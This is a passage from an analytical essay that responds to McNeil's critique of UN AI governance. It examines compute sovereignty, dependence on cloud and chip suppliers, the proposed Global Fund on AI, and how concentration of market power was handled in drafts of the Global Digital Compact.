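The Panel gives little weight to who owns a data centre. In section 2.4 of its United Nations report, it writes that countries increasingly need compute within their borders for autonomy, leverage and national security, "whether private or public". McNeil doesn't quote this sentence, but his main example is an objection to it. In that example, a domestic firm builds a data centre in an imaginary country, which may have no more control over AI than before.

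The example combines three purchases that tie the country to its suppliers in different ways. The country owns the Nvidia chips, so it can keep running them even if Nvidia stops selling to it. It rents the cloud services from Microsoft or Amazon. It has no copy of most OpenAI models and can only send them requests and receive answers. A country could avoid one of these ties and keep the other two, so anyone measuring "dependence on Big Tech" needs to assess each tie separately.

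### Where the machines are, who runs them and who makes the chips

In *AI Compute Sovereignty*, Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu (2025) divide compute sovereignty into three questions: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. They answered these questions for nine public cloud providers that together hold about 70 percent of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists the nine as Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States; Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China; and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

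In a count of 225 cloud regions, which are clusters of large, connected data centres, 132 had AI accelerators, the specialised chips that train and run AI models. China had 22 of these regions, the United States 26 and the European Union 27. The 132 regions were spread across 33 countries. Twenty-four of those countries had chips suitable for training models, and the other nine had only chips for running models that someone else had trained. Brazil was the only South American country among the 33, and South Africa the only African one.

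Only the United States, China and a handful of European countries had AI data centres run by their own cloud companies. Only the United States and China had domestic chip suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*, a graphic based on the Oxford data. A German company that rents out compute in Germany therefore still relies on imported chips, even though both the location and the ownership are domestic.

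The count treats a region with a few hundred chips the same as one with a hundred thousand. The OECD, which has automated a similar method, warns that the method detects which chips are on offer but not how many there are. The count also covers only nine providers, which leaves out smaller local clouds, as Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge. Because it covers only public clouds, it also omits the supercomputers that governments and universities run for themselves. It therefore probably understates the number of countries with some AI compute of their own.

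In a broader study, *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) searched public sources for data centre projects outside the United States and found 775, built or planned, in 123 countries and worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects but accounted for 48 percent of the investment, because their projects included many of the largest. Among projects that involved AI, American companies accounted for 56 percent of the investment and domestic operators outside China for 19 percent.

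The researchers could not find an operator for 36 percent of the total investment, partly because many projects were still plans. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. Every AI project whose chips they could identify used American designs. Their data end in the third quarter of 2024, before the recent surge in national AI projects.

An operator's nationality matters because governments can claim authority over their own companies abroad. Richardson and colleagues note that both the United States and China have laws that compel their companies to hand over data wherever it is stored. If Microsoft runs a data centre in Kenya, Kenya has authority over it, but the United States can also claim authority because Microsoft is an American company. When the two governments disagree, the outcome depends on treaties, bargaining power and what Microsoft decides to do.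 McNeil is therefore right that locating a data centre in a country doesn't settle who controls it.

### How a customer becomes tied to a supplier

The first purchase is often sensible. Nvidia sells "AI factories", complete data centres whose chips, networking and software are designed to work together, which saves a government with few specialist engineers years of work. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, a Stanford University brief by Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026), reports that in some cases they can be running within 90 days. Meinhardt and colleagues found AI factories led or supported by Nvidia in 25 countries, including Ecuador, Armenia and Vietnam. They also cite an estimate that sovereign AI accounts for about $30 billion, or 14 percent, of Nvidia's revenue. ICTworks, a website about technology and development, calls Nvidia's chief executive the loudest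 advocate of sovereign AI.

Once a customer has chosen a supplier, its engineers write programs for the supplier's chips, its staff learn the supplier's tools, and its data ends up in the supplier's formats. Leaving means redoing much of this work. Suppose a hospital network pays $1 million a year for cloud services, and a rival offers the same for $900,000. If moving would cost $400,000 in rewriting, testing and retraining, the network would need four years to recover that money, so it will probably stay. Economists call the $400,000 a switching cost, and it lets the current supplier charge more than its rivals without losing the customer.

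Proprietary software makes switching suppliers more expensive. A program that uses only standard tools can run on almost any cloud, but one built around Amazon's own database and login services needs rewriting to run elsewhere. CIO Dive reports that the Stanford researchers also found that switching from Nvidia to AMD or Intel would be expensive. Compute credits can also make switching expensive, because the customer may have built its systems around the supplier's tools by the time the credit runs out.

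A supplier can raise its prices, but it or its government can also cut the customer off. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including some Anthropic employees, and that the company responded by disabling the models for everyone. Anthropic also asked Amazon's cloud unit to revoke access for "all users in all regions", according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, so it made no difference whether a customer used an Amazon data centre in Virginia or in Cape Town.

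The order came in a secret letter without warning, and it is unclear whether the law allows it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* says it is unsettled whether a company "exports" anything when its model answers a prompt from abroad. The practical damage was limited because Anthropic's less powerful models kept working and, judging by an Al Jazeera reporter's remarks at the Panel's launch, access came back within three weeks. A customer whose software worked with several companies' models could have switched. But the episode gives McNeil an actual case, which his article lacks, of foreign users losing a frontier model overnight through no choice of their own.

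Export controls on chips work more slowly, because they can delay new machines and replacements but don't stop machines that are already running. Kazakhstan's first supercomputer arrived late because of American controls on Nvidia chips, according to Meinhardt and colleagues. The Gulf states, with far more money, had the same problem. Aroko, a newsletter, describes their AI programmes as effectively frozen until November 2025, when the Commerce Department approved a large shipment of Nvidia chips and attached security requirements.

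Suppliers have responded to these fears with "sovereign" cloud contracts. Microsoft, for example, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so that it can't read their data. But this wouldn't keep the service running if the US government ordered Microsoft to suspend it. Microsoft and Amazon have promised to challenge in court any order to suspend services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues take the promise as an admission that these products don't remove customers from American jurisdiction.

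### What new customers do to market share

None of this means that the dominant companies' share of the market must grow. Let *M* be the size of the market today and *s* the share that the dominant companies, or incumbents, already have. Let *N* be the new demand that comes from the spread of AI, and *r* the share of it that they win. Their new share is

(*sM* + *rN*) / (*M* + *N*)

Subtracting the old share, *s*, leaves *N*(*r* − *s*) / (*M* + *N*). The incumbents' share therefore rises only if *r* is greater than *s*, meaning that they win a larger share of new customers than they have of existing ones.

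Suppose the incumbents sell 90 of the 100 units in a market. New countries then buy 20 more units, 16 of them from the incumbents. The incumbents now sell 106 of 120 units, so their share has fallen from 90 to 88.3 percent. Their sales have grown by 18 percent, while their rivals' sales have grown by 40 percent, from 10 units to 14. By the usual measure the market is a little less concentrated, even though the incumbents are bigger and more countries depend on them.

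McNeil's main claim, that the UN's vision entrenches concentration, would be false in this example, but his worry about dependence would be justified. Switching costs could later make the main claim true too. If customers buy another 40 units, and the incumbents win 38 of them because leaving is too expensive, their share returns to its starting level of 90 percent. Further sales at that rate would push it higher.

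The available data don't give a reliable value for *r*. *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index by the American think tank CNAS, lists 185 government-backed AI projects and finds Nvidia chips in 45 percent of those that build infrastructure. That is far below Nvidia's share of the world market, which the Panel puts at 80 percent or more. The gap doesn't show that Nvidia does badly with governments, because many projects don't disclose their chips and the index counts projects rather than money.

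The formula is more informative about legal reach. Richardson and colleagues estimate that the United States could claim jurisdiction over 76 percent of the world's compute. That figure combines the 54 percent on American soil with the compute that American companies operate abroad, which they put at 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent. If new data centres abroad follow the same pattern, *r* is 48 percent and *s* is 76 percent, so each one reduces the share under American jurisdiction. Adding 20 units abroad to a world total of 100 would lower that share to 71 percent, but the amount would rise from 76 units to almost 86.

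This assumes that the United States adds no AI compute in the meantime. But Epoch AI estimates that 72 percent of new AI compute since 2022 has gone there, so construction in Texas and Virginia probably affects the American share much more than anything poorer countries buy.

A single project can also reduce concentration in one market while increasing it in another. Meinhardt and colleagues think that Nvidia sells to governments and telecom companies partly to rely less on Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which are developing their own chips. When a national telecom company opens an AI factory, Nvidia sells more chips, and some customers may leave those three cloud companies, which would make the cloud market less concentrated.

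### Three projects in Abu Dhabi, Cape Town and South Korea

CNAS defines a sovereign AI project as one with government backing, material public investment and an explicit link to national strategy. More than three fifths of the projects in its index have a disclosed foreign partner, and four fifths of those, or about half of all projects, involve an American company. Three projects in the index, which was last updated in August 2026, make a useful comparison.

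| | Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | African Compute Initiative | A.X K1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | United Arab Emirates | South Africa | South Korea |
| Owner or lead | Abu Dhabi's Department of Government Enablement | University of Cape Town | SK Telecom, with the science ministry as sponsor |
| Operator | Oracle (US) | University of Cape Town | SK Telecom and Korean partners |
| Chips | More than 4,000 Nvidia Blackwell | Not disclosed | Up to 1,536 Nvidia H200 |
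| Money | $3.54 billion budget | Grant of about $4.2 million; British and Canadian public funders | SK Telecom bought the chips; government grants of undisclosed size |
| Terms | Access through Oracle's cloud; details not public | Shared access for African universities; prices and allocation rules not yet published | Anyone may download, change and sell the model |
| Status | Operating | In development | Operating |

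Abu Dhabi's cloud is the closest to McNeil's example. The government owns it, the machines are in the emirate and the data is supposed to stay there, but Oracle, an American company, runs it on American chips. The budget works out at up to $885,000 per chip, so it presumably covers much more than hardware. Abu Dhabi has gained computing capacity and some protection for its data. But if the US government ordered Oracle to stop providing the service, Abu Dhabi would have to find another operator or learn to run the cloud itself.

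The Cape Town project is much more independent in how it operates. The university will run the servers itself with OpenStack and Ceph, open-source programs for managing a cloud and storing data, so its researchers won't be tied to Amazon's or Microsoft's tools. The project's budget is less than one eight-hundredth of Abu Dhabi's, and the plan is to serve about 100 users in the first year and 300 at five or more institutions by the third. The university now depends on foreign aid instead of a cloud company. That aid can also end, and the university will still need to buy chips from an outside supplier.

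South Korea's project fits McNeil's critique least well. SK Telecom, a private company, bought the Nvidia chips with its own money. It led a group of Korean firms and universities that trained a language model with 519 billion parameters from scratch and released the weights for anyone to use. The group includes Rebellions, a Korean maker of AI chips, but it trained the model on Nvidia's. Private investment gave the country a model that no foreign company can withdraw, and its remaining dependence is on chips for the next model.

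A country's dependence has more to do with who operates the system, and what the country would still have if the supplier left, than with where the money came from. Abu Dhabi's project belongs to a government but relies on Oracle, while a private company paid for South Korea's chips and kept control of the results.

McNeil could reply that most countries have no company like SK Telecom, so private investment in AI there is mostly foreign. World Bank figures support him. Low-income countries had less than 0.1 percent of the world's co-location capacity (space in data centres that rent to several customers) in June 2025, and the United States supplied an estimated 87 percent of cloud computing exports. Okolo and Raji (2026), in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance*, add that many trained researchers from poorer countries move abroad for better pay and equipment, which leaves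 fewer people at home to run an independent system. There is therefore good reason to think that private investment will create more dependence in Malawi than in South Korea.

The trend among governments is less clear. Among the sovereign compute projects CNAS tracks, the share with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between April and August 2026, and such projects make up about half of those added since January. Some of these projects may just have disclosed less about their suppliers. CNAS still finds it hard to imagine any sovereign compute project outside China being wholly independent of American technology in the near future.

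### Open-weight models

McNeil's example assumes that the country uses OpenAI's models. The country could instead download an open-weight model, which nobody could take back. In the United Nations report, the Panel calls this a "sovereignty advantage" of such models, but it also sets out their risks.

In a table, the Panel compares four ways of releasing a model. It rates outsiders' control as "none" for proprietary models, medium for open-weight models, and medium to high for open-source models, whose developers also publish some of what is needed to reproduce them, such as training data. Control is highest when the whole development process is open, which is rare. The Panel rates the developer's ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient" for proprietary models and "almost none" for the other three.

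By these ratings, nearly all the loss of safety comes from releasing the weights. A government that has accepted this loss could also ask for the training data and gain more control at little further risk.

The risk of misuse is serious, and it grows as the models improve. The Panel warns that open-weight models may reach capabilities that could threaten national infrastructure if misused. Criminals could strip the safeguards from the same model a health ministry uses to sort patient records, then use it to attack the ministry's hospitals. Countries with weak cyberdefences stand to gain a lot from models that nobody can withdraw, but they would also be easy targets.

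Governments already rely heavily on open-weight models. CNAS identified the base model for 25 national model projects, and 14 of them adapted a version of Meta's Llama. Models from France's Mistral, Google and China's Alibaba were the next most common. Another 21 projects trained models from scratch, more than twice as many as at the end of 2024. A country that adapts Llama can keep using the version it has, but if Meta stops publishing new ones, the country's model will gradually fall behind.

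Large models still need a lot of hardware. At one byte per parameter, the weights of a trillion-parameter model take up about 1,000 gigabytes, and just holding them in memory would take 13 Nvidia H100 chips. A government that can't afford such machines would have to rent them. Open weights make it easier to switch hosting companies, though, because the same files can run in any data centre with suitable chips.

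### Chinese suppliers

Some countries might prefer to depend on China, or on both China and the United States. CNAS counts China's open-weight models among the alternatives to American technology, but finds that no other country offers as complete a range of what an AI project needs as the United States. A ministry that switched from Llama to one of Alibaba's models would rely on a Chinese company instead of an American one for new versions. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese data-centre operators mainly in Africa and South Asia, in countries such as Ghana, Zambia and Bangladesh, but Chinese firms had little visible role in AI projects outside China.

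Lehdonvirta (2025) describes cloud computing as a network with two centres, the United States and China, which depend less on other countries than anyone else does. Few countries buy from both, which limits the bargaining power that two rival suppliers should give them. Richardson and colleagues identified American operators but no Chinese ones in 26 countries, and Chinese operators but no American ones in eight. Only Chile, Kenya, Namibia, Norway and Saudi Arabia had both. Political pressure can also narrow the choice. G42, the Emirati company whose infrastructure supports Abu Dhabi's cloud, had earlier ended its partnership with China's Huawei under American pressure, according to Aroko.

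Brookings (2026) proposes "managed interdependence" as a realistic alternative to self-sufficiency. A government would work out where it depends on foreigners, use several suppliers where it can, and sign contracts that let it move its data and software elsewhere. This would lower switching costs and would have helped a customer that lost access to Fable 5 in June. It would help much less with chips, because there are few suppliers.

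Others think that worrying too much about dependence could also do harm. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that for countries behind the technological frontier, adopting AI quickly can matter more than sovereignty. The Tony Blair Institute goes further and warns that countries that fail to adopt AI at scale may lose some of their sovereignty to those that do. That warning is plausible for a country whose tax office or army falls behind its neighbours', but less convincing for the hospital network, which could spend a few extra months negotiating the right to take its data and software elsewhere without most of its patients noticing the delay.

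## The proposed Global Fund on AI

McNeil extends his argument about dependence to the Global Fund on AI, which he calls the Panel's "proposed response" to countries' reliance on foreign infrastructure. But the Panel didn't propose the fund. In part of one sentence in section 2.4 of the United Nations report, it attributes the idea to Secretary-General Guterres and adds only that such financing "may help". The Panel didn't design the fund, estimate its cost or compare it with alternatives, so objections to how it would work should go to Guterres and the Advisory Body. Those objections still count against the UN's wider agenda, which is McNeil's main target.

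### From a recommendation to a $3 billion target

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended the fund in September 2024 to "put a floor under the AI divide", meaning that every country should have at least some skills, data, models and compute. It did not promise anyone the most advanced computing, and noted that even the richest countries and companies struggle to get it.

Member states adopted the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* the same month. In it, they asked the Secretary-General for "innovative voluntary financing options" that took the recommendation into account, rather than creating a fund. They emphasised investment from the private sector and philanthropy. They told him to consult potential contributors and the UN system but did not mention the countries that would receive the money. Those countries could still comment once the options reached the General Assembly.

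Guterres replied in July 2025 with the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), which suggests an initial commitment of $1 billion to $3 billion. By February 2026, the top of that range had become the target. In *Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*, Guterres told his audience in New Delhi that $3 billion was less than 1 percent of a single technology company's annual revenue, which is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. He called it "a small price for AI diffusion that benefits all", including the businesses that build AI. His remarks are much closer than the Panel's own wording to the view McNeil attributes to the Panel.

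The fund's progress since then is harder to trace. The United Nations' *Objective 5.9* page, which tracks work on the Compact, lists the financing report as completed, but submitting a report doesn't raise any money. In July 2026 the Panel still described the fund as proposed. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* that Guterres is stepping down after ten years. Because the Compact asked for options and not for a fund, his successor could probably let the idea drop without defying member states.

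The Advisory Body also recommended a network of centres that would share training, compute and data, and this project has got further than the fund. Fudan University in Shanghai, whose AI governance centre is a founding member, reports that the network held its founding ceremony in Geneva on 5 July 2026, after almost two years of preparation. Its members come from 19 countries and organisations, and they plan joint courses and wider use of open computing and data infrastructure. In the financing report, Guterres gives such a network a role in arranging in-kind contributions, so countries may be able to receive donated services through the UN before they can receive money from the fund.

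### What the fund would buy and who would pay

The United Nations financing report sorts countries into five tiers by AI capacity. Countries in the lowest tier have unreliable electricity and internet, very little compute and usually no national AI strategy. The fund would start by helping a group of these countries reach the next tier within two to four years. A country in that tier has some basic compute in its universities or government offices, a small number of specialists, and pilot projects in fields such as health and farming.

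The UN AI Advisory Body gives examples of what a "relatively modest" fund could buy. One is a shared computing facility for training small and medium-sized models, such as a model that teaches farmers in their own language. Developers could also use the facility to adapt open-source models, and their fees would help cover its running costs. The fund could pay for datasets that no company has a commercial reason to produce. A country could keep most of these resources if a supplier left.

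For countries in the two lowest tiers, the financing report suggests a small amount of local compute supplemented by the cloud, because this costs less at the start. They would move towards their own facilities as they advanced, which would give them more autonomy. The plan depends on them still being able to afford to leave the cloud by then, and a government that has spent five years building its systems around one company's tools may not be able to.

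In the UN's favour, the fund is meant for countries that private investors mostly avoid because the returns are too low. McNeil worries about what private investment does to a country's independence, but without the fund, some of these countries might have no AI capacity at all, or only what a charity and a technology company decide to offer.

Governments and philanthropies would provide the core funding, and development banks could add loans. Guterres also suggests that large technology platforms could donate between 0.01 and 0.05 percent of the value of certain transactions. Even at the higher rate, raising $3 billion would require $6 trillion of transactions. He cites as a precedent a charge on airline tickets that took nearly two decades to raise $2.5 billion for Unitaid, a global health agency. The platforms' contributions would be voluntary, so the companies could stop paying at any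 time.

Another of his options is for creditor countries to cancel debts if the debtor invests an equivalent amount in AI. This would cost the debtor no more than repaying the loan, but the debtor would have to spend the savings on AI even if it needed teachers or clean water more. McNeil's complaint that the UN asks how countries should adopt AI, not whether they should, applies well here.

The target is within reach of large donors. AsiaOne's *Gates Foundation warns AI could widen inequality as foundation pledges $1.2b* (2026) reports a pledge of US$1 billion (the headline is in Singapore dollars) to improve access to AI. That equals the low end of the UN's range. But according to the financing report, donors have announced several AI funds without saying clearly where the money would come from.

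### What counts as an in-kind contribution

The UN AI Advisory Body lists training programmes, time, compute, models and curated datasets as possible in-kind contributions, which companies and others would provide at "lower than-market cost". That covers discounts as well as gifts. Guterres says in the United Nations financing report that companies could give up some or all of their usual profit on services such as compute credits or AI courses "in exchange for access to emerging markets and talent pools". A cloud company could therefore count as a contributor without losing any money.

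This passage is better evidence for McNeil's critique than anything in the Panel's report, though he doesn't cite it. The financing report explicitly presents new markets as the reward for companies that contribute, and its conclusion repeats that neglected regions "will become new markets for innovation, services and growth".

McNeil's description of the fund fits the 2024 version better than the 2025 one. In 2024, the Advisory Body wanted a single fund to pool money and in-kind contributions. Under the 2025 financing report, the fund would handle only money, and a separate matching service would connect companies' offers of compute or training with countries that could use them. If the UN keeps this division, the objection to donated compute applies mainly to the matching service, and a government could take a grant from the fund without accepting any company's compute credits.

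As a safeguard, the financing report says the matching service would help countries only at their request and in line with their national AI strategies. But the report also says that 84 percent of the least developed countries had no such strategy in 2024. A ministry with no strategy and few engineers may accept whatever a company offers.

The companies could also come from outside the United States. Institutions from China, India and Senegal helped lead the preparations for the new network, and the 13 signatories that Fudan University names include no American institution. McNeil writes about dependence on technology companies from the Global North, but a country that received free training and computing time from China could become dependent in the same way.

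### How free credits could create paying customers

Suppose a cloud company gives a health ministry $3 million in credits to use over three years. The ministry's engineers build a system for tracking disease outbreaks, using the company's own database and AI tools. After three years the credits run out, and the company charges $1 million a year. The ministry can pay, rebuild the system on another cloud, or switch it off.

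McNeil expects recipients to remain reliant on the companies that control the infrastructure, which in this example means that the ministry pays. This would require moving elsewhere to be expensive and the ministry to have $1 million a year to spend. Moving is often expensive, but it is much less certain that ministries in the countries the fund would help first would have the money. A poor ministry might have to switch the system off. The company would then gain no customer, and the country would lose something its doctors had started to rely on. The credits are more likely to produce a paying customer in a middle-income country with a growing budget.

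Earlier programmes provide little evidence for either side. McNeil cites none. The United Nations financing report describes four cases of non-financial support, none involving cloud credits. In one, an organisation called Possible trained health workers in remote parts of Nepal to use AI in diagnosis, set up open-source health records and used donated equipment for telemedicine. People there could keep using the equipment and software if the donors left. This suggests that in-kind help needn't create much dependence, but the report gives no figures on the project's results.

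Another case is a German training course for officials. The financing report says more than 87 percent of graduates "implemented national AI strategies within 18 months". It doesn't say how many would have done so without the course, and since governments choose whom to send, many graduates may already have been working on a strategy. In any case, a course on regulation doesn't commit anyone to paying for cloud services.

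*UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026) describes a newer programme, Horizon 1000, in which the Gates Foundation, OpenAI and the governments of Rwanda, Kenya, South Africa and Nigeria will bring AI tools to 1,000 primary health clinics. It could provide a better test, but it is too new to show what happens when outside support ends. In a few years, researchers could check who is paying for the models, whether any clinics have changed supplier, and how many have stopped using the tools.

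For now, the best reason to believe McNeil's mechanism is that companies have an incentive to make it work, because access to emerging markets is valuable to a cloud company only if it expects to sell there. But nobody in this dispute has shown how often free credits lead to purchases that the recipient later regrets.

### Which designs would create less dependence

The fund's effect on dependence would vary a good deal with its rules, many of which the UN has yet to write.

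| Choice | Less dependence | More dependence | What the UN documents propose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form of help | Cash | Credits for one company's cloud | Both |
| Purchasing | Open tenders, with a right to move data and software | Purchases tied to the donor's products | No rule on tenders or on moving |
| Facilities | A computing centre that several countries share | A separate account with a cloud company for each user | Both, with more emphasis on sharing in the UN AI Advisory Body's version |
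| Governance | No seats for companies that sell to recipients | Seats for donors that are also suppliers | Private-sector board members in 2024; donors on the steering committee in 2025 |

Cash is better than credits because the recipient can choose the supplier, but it doesn't guarantee independence. The largest cloud companies have low costs and could win many open tenders. The right to leave a supplier is therefore at least as important as the choice between cash and credits, and the fund could require it in every contract it pays for. The Advisory Body wants AI models, infrastructure and data to be interoperable, which would make leaving easier. The financing report includes an exit strategy for the fund itself, but none for countries that want to leave a supplier.

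Sharing a computing centre would help small countries, which might not have enough work to fill one on their own. The UN AI Advisory Body mentions a company in the Global South that spent $70 million renting chips for a three-month training run, and says that owning them would have cost many times less. That is plausible only if the company would have kept using the chips long afterwards, since buying chips normally costs far more than renting them for three months. The Advisory Body also warns that compute can lie idle or quickly become outdated, and a centre that served ten countries would be less likely to waste it.

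Others have suggested similar arrangements. The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) proposes regional hubs with shared compute and a voluntary trust fund or credit mechanism. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) recommends "compute coalitions", in which countries pool their computing resources to depend less on the United States and China. One of its examples is an African initiative that charges for AI services in local currencies, which protects users from higher bills when their currency falls against the dollar. Shared computing centres would still need imported chips, and smaller members would depend on whichever country hosted the machines.

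The proposed governance rules are vague on the most important point, conflicts of interest. The United Nations financing report proposes a steering committee of donors, UN agencies and other stakeholders, including representatives of the recipients. Independent technical panels would assess investments, and a separate advisory group would give smaller donors and civil society a say "without undue preponderance of commercial interests". But the report has no rule to keep a large technology company that gives enough money off the steering committee, even if the company also hopes to sell to the recipients.

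If the fund kept all companies out, it would lose some expertise and perhaps some donations. A milder rule would bar members from decisions that affect their own sales. To check whether that rule worked, outsiders would need to know which suppliers the fund had paid. The financing report proposes making contributions and decisions public but publishing financial results only "in the aggregate", so the accounts might not show that a donor had earned back twice its gift in cloud fees.

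The UN's models for the fund come from global health. The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, which has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, gives recipient governments and affected communities seats on its board and releases money as countries meet agreed targets. Gavi, the vaccine alliance, raised money early by selling bonds against donors' future pledges. Vaccines are a poor comparison for cloud computing, because a vaccinated child stays protected after the supplier leaves. HIV treatment is a closer comparison, since patients need the drugs for life and someone has to keep paying. The AI fund would be time-limited, with most of its results due within four years, and the UN hasn't explained who would pay for electricity, repairs and new chips after that.

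### What $3 billion could change

The fund would be tiny compared with the industry's spending. The five American hyperscalers in the Panel's spending chart expect to invest about $770 billion in 2026, and the fund's $3 billion would be 0.4 percent of that. Abu Dhabi's sovereign cloud has a larger budget, at $3.54 billion.

The UN AI Advisory Body hoped that wider access to the infrastructure for building and testing models would help reduce the concentration of power in a few technology companies. A $3 billion fund is too small to change that concentration much. By the Panel's comparison, the five hyperscalers account for about 75 percent of world spending. If the whole fund became extra investment in a single year, their share would fall to 74.8 percent if other organisations did all the investing, or rise to 75.1 percent if the hyperscalers did. It is therefore hard to support either the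 hope that the fund could reduce concentration worldwide or the fear that it could entrench it.

McNeil could answer that the fund is supposed to attract much more money than it spends. The financing report calls for it to draw in development loans and to create demand for new infrastructure as countries advance. If every dollar from the fund brought in ten more, the total would be $33 billion, only about 4 percent of what the hyperscalers plan to invest this year.

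The effect on a single country could be much larger. The financing report counts 92 vulnerable states, including the least developed countries, landlocked developing countries and small island states. An equal split of $3 billion would give each about $33 million, roughly eight times the grant for the University of Cape Town's computing project. In a country with almost no compute, that could pay for the government's first AI systems and train many of the engineers who run them. If all those systems ran on one company's cloud, its competitors would struggle to win later government contracts, even though the deal would be too small to notice in the company's accounts.

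## How concentration was treated in the UN documents of 2023 and 2024

The Advisory Body hoped its fund would help reduce the concentration of power in a few technology companies. McNeil thinks member states then dropped the subject. He writes that the Advisory Body warned of concentration but that such concerns were "largely absent" from the Global Digital Compact.

### What the Advisory Body wrote

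McNeil is right about the warning. In its final report of September 2024, the UN AI Advisory Body writes that the development of AI "concentrates power and wealth on a global scale" and that the concentration of decision-making in the industry "cannot be justified". It lists "power concentration" and "technological dependency" separately among the risks to the economy, a distinction McNeil tends to blur.

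The Advisory Body polled 348 AI experts from 68 countries in May 2024, and 74 percent were concerned or very concerned about harm from inequalities such as the concentration of wealth and power in a few hands. Slightly more were concerned about damage to the reliability of information (78 percent) and the use of AI by states in armed conflict (75 percent). The invitations went mostly to people in the networks of the Advisory Body and the UN's technology envoy, so the poll doesn't represent AI experts in general.

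The UN AI Advisory Body also describes two possible futures. In one, fewer and fewer corporations develop larger and more powerful models. In the other, many developers around the world build small and medium-sized models that work together. It says its recommendations are meant to make the second more likely, so it did have a goal for market structure.

Opinions differ about how well the interim report of December 2023, also titled *Governing AI for Humanity*, dealt with concentration. Timcke (2024), in *Deficits, Gaps, and Compromises in the UN's “Governing AI for Humanity”*, found concerns about concentrated power less prominent in the final report than in the "first draft", by which he presumably means the interim one. But some people who sent the Advisory Body comments on the interim report thought it said too little, and wanted it to explain how companies' practices of collecting training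 data and keeping it secret lead to economic concentration. Both complaints could be fair, because the final report could give the subject less prominence while explaining parts of it better.

### The seven recommendations

The UN AI Advisory Body recommended that the UN create:

1. an international scientific panel to report every year on AI's capabilities, opportunities and risks
2. a policy dialogue on AI governance, held twice a year
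3. an exchange where standards bodies, companies and others would compare AI standards and look for gaps
4. a network of centres offering training, compute and data
5. a global fund for AI
6. a global framework for AI training data
7. an AI office in the UN Secretariat to support the other six.

None of these would give anyone the power to regulate an AI company, break it up, or make it share what it owns. The data framework comes closest to changing who controls AI. It would promote data trusts, which manage data on behalf of the people it comes from, and marketplaces for anonymised data. Start-ups could use these to obtain data if they can't collect as much as Google. The Advisory Body hoped that this would limit "further economic concentration". But the framework would create no new rights over data, so Google could keep its existing data to itself and buy more in the new marketplaces.

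The network and the fund would give more people access to compute without taking any from its present owners. The dialogue could address market power more directly, because the UN AI Advisory Body suggests the use of competition law against concentrated power as a possible workshop topic, one of four examples in a sub-paragraph on how the dialogue might work. The scientific panel would help define degrees of openness in AI, which could make it harder for a company to advertise a model as open while withholding most of what others need to reproduce it.

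The Advisory Body deliberately kept its proposals modest. It considered recommending an international AI agency but decided against it for the time being. Commenters on the interim report had said that monitoring and enforcement would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for them. The Advisory Body did not rule out stronger institutions if the risks became more acute.

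Timcke, a researcher at the Cape Town think tank Research ICT Africa, objects that the final report draws attention away from the physical basis of AI, including where data centres are, which laws govern them and who directly controls them. He does think common international rules could help weaker countries, because a patchwork of rules favours powerful countries and those that started early, which can navigate it and promote their own interests. But he complains that the Advisory Body made no concerted effort to direct investment towards the Global South. McNeil fears the effects of such investment if it comes from the dominant companies, so the two could disagree about whether a new data centre in Nairobi would be a good thing.

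### The Compact from draft to draft

The Advisory Body published its final report on 19 September 2024, three days before governments adopted the Compact, so they had only the interim report for most of the negotiations. McNeil's account of a warning followed by a retreat therefore simplifies the order of events.

The drafts also show that language on concentration was added during the negotiations. The United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Zero Draft*, the starting point for the talks, lists ten principles, none of which mentions concentration or market power. Its closest statement is that access to data and its benefits are unequally distributed.

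Critics noticed the gap at once. In its *Submission to the Global Digital Compact (GDC) zero draft*, sent in April 2024, Global Partners Digital, a group that works on human rights and technology, regretted the lack of any reference to "combatting power concentration and market dominance". It argued that dominant companies can leave people with fewer ways to find information and express themselves. An essay first published by the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries, calls concentration "the elephant in the room". Bot Populi, a website of the Indian organisation IT for Change, later republished it.

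In May the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact Rev.1* (2024) introduced paragraph 8(f), which states that inclusion in the digital economy "requires tackling existing concentrations of technological capacity and market power". The timing suggests that the criticism had some effect, though the drafts don't record who proposed the sentence. It appears in the list of principles, but Global Partners Digital had raised the issue under the objective on the digital economy, which contains commitments. The group had also suggested that one of those commitments mention "diverse, distributed and competitive" innovation programmes, but the adopted version refers only to "innovation programmes".

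The United Nations then issued two more drafts, *Global Digital Compact rev. 2* (2024) on 26 June and *GDC Rev 3* (2024) on 11 July. The July draft went out under a silence procedure, in which a text passes unless a government objects before the deadline. A fourth revision followed, so the July draft evidently didn't pass as it stood.

| | Zero draft | Rev. 1 (May) | Rev. 2 (June) | Rev. 3 (July) | Adopted text (September) |
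|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration | Not mentioned | Paragraph 8(f), plus a sentence on concentrations of data | Both kept | 8(f) kept, data sentence removed, "fair competition" added | As in Rev. 3 |
| Technology transfer | Voluntary and on mutually agreed terms | On mutually agreed terms | As in Rev. 1 | Same terms, now also among the principles | As in Rev. 3 |
| Financing for AI | A fund with a $100 million target | A fund starting with $100 million | A fund with no amount | "Innovative financing options" instead of a fund | Voluntary options that take the Advisory Body's fund proposal into account |
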